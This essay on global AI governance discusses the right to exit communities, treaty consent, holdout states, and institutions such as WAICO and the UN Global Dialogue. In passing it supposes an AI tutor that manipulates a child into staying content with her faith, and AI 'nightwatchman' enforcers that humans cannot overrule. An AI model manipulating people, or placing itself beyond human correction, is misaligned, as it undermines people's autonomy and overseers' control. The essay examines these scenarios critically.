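Suppose 5,000 believers own a valley in common. Their charter bans outside books, the internet and any talk of other societies. The founders grew up elsewhere and knew what they were giving up, but thirty years later most residents have never lived anywhere else. Ruth, a founder, is happy there. Her daughter Miriam is 15 and doesn't know that other societies exist. Daniel is 30 and heard about them from a lost hiker. He wants to leave, but he owns nothing, and his wife and children are staying.

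The valley has no wall and hasn't attacked anyone. The central authority still has to decide whether its people are free to leave.

Ruth clearly is. Daniel can leave, but he would be penniless and lose his family. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Hutterites whose colony had expelled them for joining another church had no right to a share of its property. If the authority ruled that way, Daniel's right to leave would be of little use to him. If it made the valley pay him a share, a few dozen departures might force the others to sell the land. The authority would also have to decide where his children should live.

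Miriam can't ask to go somewhere she has never heard of, so UniGov would send a teacher. The elders would rightly object that the class would ruin what they came to the valley for, because a faith that children hold as one option among hundreds is different from one they have never thought to question. They would also dispute UniGov's claim to teach a "non-brainwashed view of the world".

Judges applying the same constitution have disagreed about such cases. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the Court should have considered what the children wanted.

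There is a good case for sending the teacher. Miriam never agreed to the charter, and she could take the class and still stay. But the case holds only if her ability to choose her own life matters more than the valley's ability to pass on its faith intact, and the elders don't believe it does. Leaving the valley alone would also take a side, because it would put her parents' wishes above an interest she doesn't know she has. Forethought's nightwatchman would presumably leave the valley alone, since it breaks none of the three rules. Ramsahoye's federation might try to end the ban.

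If the elders turned the teacher away, UniGov would have to use force or give up. National governments also enforce compulsory schooling, and most people accept their right to do so. But families who lose such a dispute can sometimes move to another country. In the 1920s, thousands of Mennonites left Canada for Mexico and Paraguay, largely because Canadian provinces were making their children attend English-language public schools. The elders couldn't avoid UniGov's class by moving, because it would be compulsory on every island.

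AI could also make the class useless. Ramsahoye warns that a state might eventually design its members never to want to leave, which is the sort of cheating that Nozick ruled out of his thought experiment. A milder version would be an AI tutor that learned what troubled Miriam about her faith and always reassured her. She could attend the class, hear about every island and go home content, and the teacher couldn't tell whether going home was really her choice. The authority would have to decide how far parents may go in shaping a child, which no society has agreed on even for ordinary upbringing.

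### Founding the enforcer and correcting it

This design answers Walzer better than a single world culture could. The valley can exist alongside communities that its elders would find appalling, and if a community's way of life turns out badly, most people don't have to live with the mistake. But the enforcer's own rules are the same for everyone.

Nozick's views on consent make those rules harder to justify as they multiply. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that a minimal state could arise without everyone's agreement, because it would only protect rights that people already have. But he concludes that an arrangement that limits people's rights, and could have arisen justly only with everyone's agreement, is unjust if even one actual person wouldn't consent. UniGov might tax people who move away after their old community has paid to educate their children, and a nightwatchman might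 tax whole colonies. By Nozick's standard, both would probably need the actual consent of the people they taxed.

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", such as a vote by everyone, but leaves open who "everyone" would include. Counting votes from other galaxies could take millions of years, and as the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages. Forethought recognises that a code that is too hard to change could preserve a bad rule indefinitely, while one that is too easy to change would let someone dangerous rewrite it. It would therefore settle the final code only after careful reflection, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only that code. Even with those guarantees, the code itself could be wrong.

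A reader who replied to Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a trial period before anyone leaves the solar system. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time, and everyone would see what went wrong before the next increase. People would reach their full share of the Sun's energy after about nine increases. Until then, radio messages between any two people would arrive within a few hours, so people could discover a bad rule and vote to change it. But they could act on what they learned only if they could still overrule the enforcers, and Forethought's nightwatchmen would have a decisive advantage so that nobody could overrule them.

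## States and peoples that refuse

Nozick's communities would need a central authority to guarantee their members' right to leave. States already have a right to stay out of most international agreements, and no higher authority granted it. Anyone founding a global order would have to respect that right, persuade states not to use it, or override it.

### What the law lets a state refuse

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that hasn't consented to it. Article 52 voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Many newly independent countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the drafters left that out. A government that signs because it would otherwise lose access to medicines has therefore validly consented.

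States can also leave some treaties. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the Security Council, but it decides for itself whether they are serious enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they didn't break the treaty when they built bombs.

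The Security Council could make that demand because every UN member has promised to carry out its decisions. It has occasionally used this power to make general laws. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass legislation against helping terrorists get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no parliament had to ratify it first. The Council could limit AI training in the same way if no permanent member vetoed it. But the consent behind such a limit would be weak, because a country that joined the UN in 1960 was hardly agreeing to rules about AI.

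Peoples without a state have a weaker claim to refuse than states do. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, asks governments to seek indigenous peoples' "free, prior and informed consent" to laws and projects that affect them. This means they must be able to decide without pressure, before the government does, and with a proper understanding of the plan. The Declaration isn't a treaty, and lawyers dispute whether a government that has consulted in good faith may go ahead after a refusal. The Declaration is clearest about relocation, which it forbids without consent.

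### Who speaks for a country

Treaty law deals mostly with governments, and how they came to power rarely matters. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated a dispute about Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica and ruled for about two years. Taft held that Tinoco's regime had been a real government because it had controlled the country, even though it had broken the constitution. Without this rule, a dictator's signature would bind nobody, so other countries couldn't rely on his promise to disarm, and his successors could ignore it.

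An autocrat's signature on a treaty shows only that he agreed to it. He might accept a global AI authority because it promised to keep him in office. His subjects would then live under two powers they hadn't chosen, and if they overthrew him, they would normally still be bound by his treaty.

Elected governments can also sign for people who object. In 1961 Canada and the United States signed the Columbia River Treaty, which led to dams that flooded valleys in British Columbia. Neither government consulted the indigenous nations who had fished the river for thousands of years. A national referendum would hardly have protected them, since they were a small minority in both countries. An AI agreement could have similar effects on people who live above useful minerals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Congolese prime minister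 linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt. Villagers who live above a cobalt deposit might want something quite different from what the government in Kinshasa wants.

A government can misrepresent its people by refusing an agreement as badly as by signing one. North Koreans never got to vote on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A dictator's refusal may therefore carry little moral weight, but overriding it doesn't mean his subjects have consented.

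### A line through the Atlantic

In the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), Spain and Portugal divided much of the world between them without asking the people who lived there. Fifteen months after Christopher Columbus returned from the Caribbean, they drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain would get newly found lands to the west and Portugal those to the east, except any that already had a Christian ruler. Neither country had a map of what it was dividing, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today largely because part of Brazil turned out to be on Portugal's side.

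Other European kings didn't consider themselves bound. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world, and French, English and Dutch ships eventually sailed where they liked. The Tupi of Brazil and the Taíno of the Caribbean had much stronger grounds to object than Francis, but they couldn't keep the Europeans out.

Spain later pretended to ask for consent. From 1513 its conquerors had orders to read out the Requerimiento, which told listeners that the pope had given their lands to the Spanish crown. It threatened them with war and slavery if they didn't submit, and said the deaths would be their own fault. Spaniards often read it in a language the listeners didn't understand, and sometimes from too far away for anyone to hear. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas wrote that he didn't know whether to laugh or cry at it.

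In the 1530s the theologian Francisco de Vitoria rejected most of Spain's justifications for conquering the Americas. He argued that the pope had no worldly power over these lands and so couldn't give them away, and that agreement out of fear and ignorance didn't count. But he also thought outsiders could use force to save innocent people from human sacrifice, even if the local population accepted the practice. He added that such a war had to end when the sacrifices did, and that it gave the rescuers no right to the land. Another Spanish scholar, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, soon cited human sacrifice to help justify the whole conquest.

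### One country that won't stop

The modern argument for overriding a refusal resembles Vitoria's, except that the refusal also endangers people outside the state that refuses. Suppose 190 countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size because their scientists fear the next models will be uncontrollable. Iceland, a democracy with cheap electricity, votes to stay out, and companies that dislike the limit build data centres there. If the scientists are right, a mistake at one of those data centres could kill people anywhere in the world.

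An experiment in Iceland that could kill everyone would endanger people elsewhere who never consented to the risk. Iceland's right to refuse protects its control over its own affairs, but such an experiment affects everyone. International law already contains a modest version of this argument. In 1941, arbitrators ruled on a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged farms in Washington State. They held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

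Getting most countries to agree might not help much, because a single careless country could cause a disaster. If each of 190 countries independently had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 85% (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰).

But most countries couldn't build such a system today. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The most dangerous holdout would therefore be the United States or China, the two countries that are hardest to overrule. Iceland would be far easier to overrule, but its refusal would matter less until better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips.

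Even if Iceland were a real threat, overriding its refusal would be justified only if the likely harm were grave and were assessed by someone other than the countries that wanted to act. The smelter's arbitrators could examine damaged crops, but according to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel on AI warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments may therefore have to rely on predictions, which can be badly wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, while UN inspectors were still asking for a few more months to look.

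Force would also have to be necessary. Other countries could first stop selling Iceland chips, offer to inspect its data centres instead of closing them, or pay it for the business it would lose. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that this approach can work. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders. China and India still held out until the members agreed in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. AI would be a harder case, because a country might gain far more by staying out than it could have gained by continuing to use old refrigerants.

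Iceland should have a fair share in making the rule, and the countries that enforce it should obey it themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol's amended rules, a vote to tighten the controls needs separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is much less equal. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated disarmament, and more than fifty years later they all still have them. Pakistan's foreign minister similarly warned in September 2026 that slowing down AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

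The restriction should also lapse unless the members vote to renew it. The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so any permanent member could prolong them by vetoing their repeal, and most lasted from 1990 to 2003. An independent body should be able to lift the restriction earlier if Iceland shows that the danger has passed.

Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis. If so, governments should agree on these conditions before the crisis, because whoever has the power to act during it is unlikely to wait for negotiations about fair shares.

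Even when all the conditions hold, the argument justifies only what is needed to remove the danger. It might justify sending inspectors into Iceland's large data centres, but not control over what Icelandic schools teach, how the country divides its fishing income or who wins its elections. It doesn't justify permanent rule either. A ban might have to last indefinitely, because people won't forget how to build dangerous AI, but the same officials needn't stay in charge of it. The treaty banning chemical weapons, for example, has no end date, but its members elect its oversight council for two-year terms.

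The argument gives no reason to interfere with people whose refusal endangers nobody. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive visitors away with arrows, and India forbids outsiders to approach. An AI disaster elsewhere could kill the islanders too, which is a reason to prevent the disaster but doesn't give anyone a right to govern them.

### A hearing in Geneva

Governments outside the United States and China are now trying to influence rules they may later have to accept or refuse. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations discussed AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Their demands differed. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, the prime minister of Barbados said that every state should have had the opportunity to shape the rules, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's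 right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Better terms might win over India, but Nigeria's objection is harder to meet because it concerns how seriously to take the danger.

All these governments can state their views at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Dialogue to discussing non-military AI for up to two days a year, after which two co-chairs write a summary. An earlier draft with the same title (United Nations, 2025) would have had governments negotiate a declaration, but the final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings".

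The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair, acknowledged criticism that the organisers couldn't accommodate every member state, the Global Network Initiative reports. The United States took part only at working level. Participants in a discussion hosted by Brookings noted that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

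Brookings reports that in the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A global authority that offered these governments only safety would be asking them to give up power for something that wasn't their top priority, so it may also need to offer help with building AI capacity.

States have equal votes in the General Assembly's committees. In November 2026 one of these committees voted 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, to approve Russia's draft resolution on AI governance, which would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But Assembly resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations, so the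 majority couldn't impose anything on the 57 states that voted against it.

### A vote in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai, gives its members more formal power. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that its Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratify the agreement, the quorum will be 26, and 18 votes could then carry a decision over China's objection. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and members can leave on a year's notice.

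On paper, WAICO therefore gives its members an equal vote and a way to leave, which few proposals for a global AI authority do. But Magliveras points out that China conceived the organisation and has so far run the project. Many members also depend on foreign technology, so a small country could vote against China in the Council and still need Chinese models. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and mostly with cooperation and access, so it has not tested whether China would obey a majority on anything vital.

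SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members and cites a Chinese estimate that they contain nearly half of the world's people. Their populations actually add up to about two fifths. The list includes democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, but also Belarus, Cuba, Laos and Myanmar, where the army overthrew an elected government in 2021. WAICO could give all these governments a vote without giving one to most of the people they rule.

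In November 2026, China became the first founding member to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

### Choosing a patron or building an alternative

The United States leads a looser group called Pax Silica, which coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and computing power. Its non-binding declaration has 24 signatories. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026), a Brazilian policy official, complains that the United States is building its AI governance "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

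Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Foreign users had no vote on the order, and no treaty bound their countries to accept it. A government that refuses to sign any agreement can still lose access to technology that its hospitals rely on.

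Joining one group may also mean refusing the other. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling partners that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft in August, couldn't determine whether the department would send it. Kazakhstan, which has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, might have to choose between them. Schoemaker, who directs a research group on digital governance in Geneva, argues that the poorest states face the starkest choice, to "accept this patron or that one". He sees the UN as the only forum where they don't have to choose a side first.

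Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies could give themselves another option by pooling their computers, data and researchers to build advanced AI together, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN and for aircraft at Airbus. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Members could share the cost of training and each run the model themselves, so a country that left might keep the models it already had.

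Brookings proposes a narrower effort focused on uses such as power grids, hospitals and railways, which it estimates would still cost several hundred billion dollars. It also points out that independence would be hard. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, which leaves it exposed to American law.

A joint project would presumably give its members votes, but not necessarily equal ones. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, whereas the European Union has about 45% of the votes in the fusion project ITER and the other members have about 10% each, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. Countries outside the project would have no vote, though they might gain another AI supplier. The members would find it easier to refuse American or Chinese terms. But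 if they caught up with the leading models, as Abecassis and colleagues hope, they could also become the holdout that worried everyone else.

### Talks between two governments

The discussions that could matter most include only the United States and China. After a summit between the two countries in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written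 statement after the talks included that agreement.

Other countries have no vote or formal hearing in these talks. That isn't necessarily wrong, because two governments don't need anyone else's permission to restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 without consulting Brazil or Nigeria, which were probably safer as a result. Washington and Beijing could limit their own AI in the same way. But they would need other countries' consent to decide how large a model India could train, or to divide up resources that belonged to neither of them.
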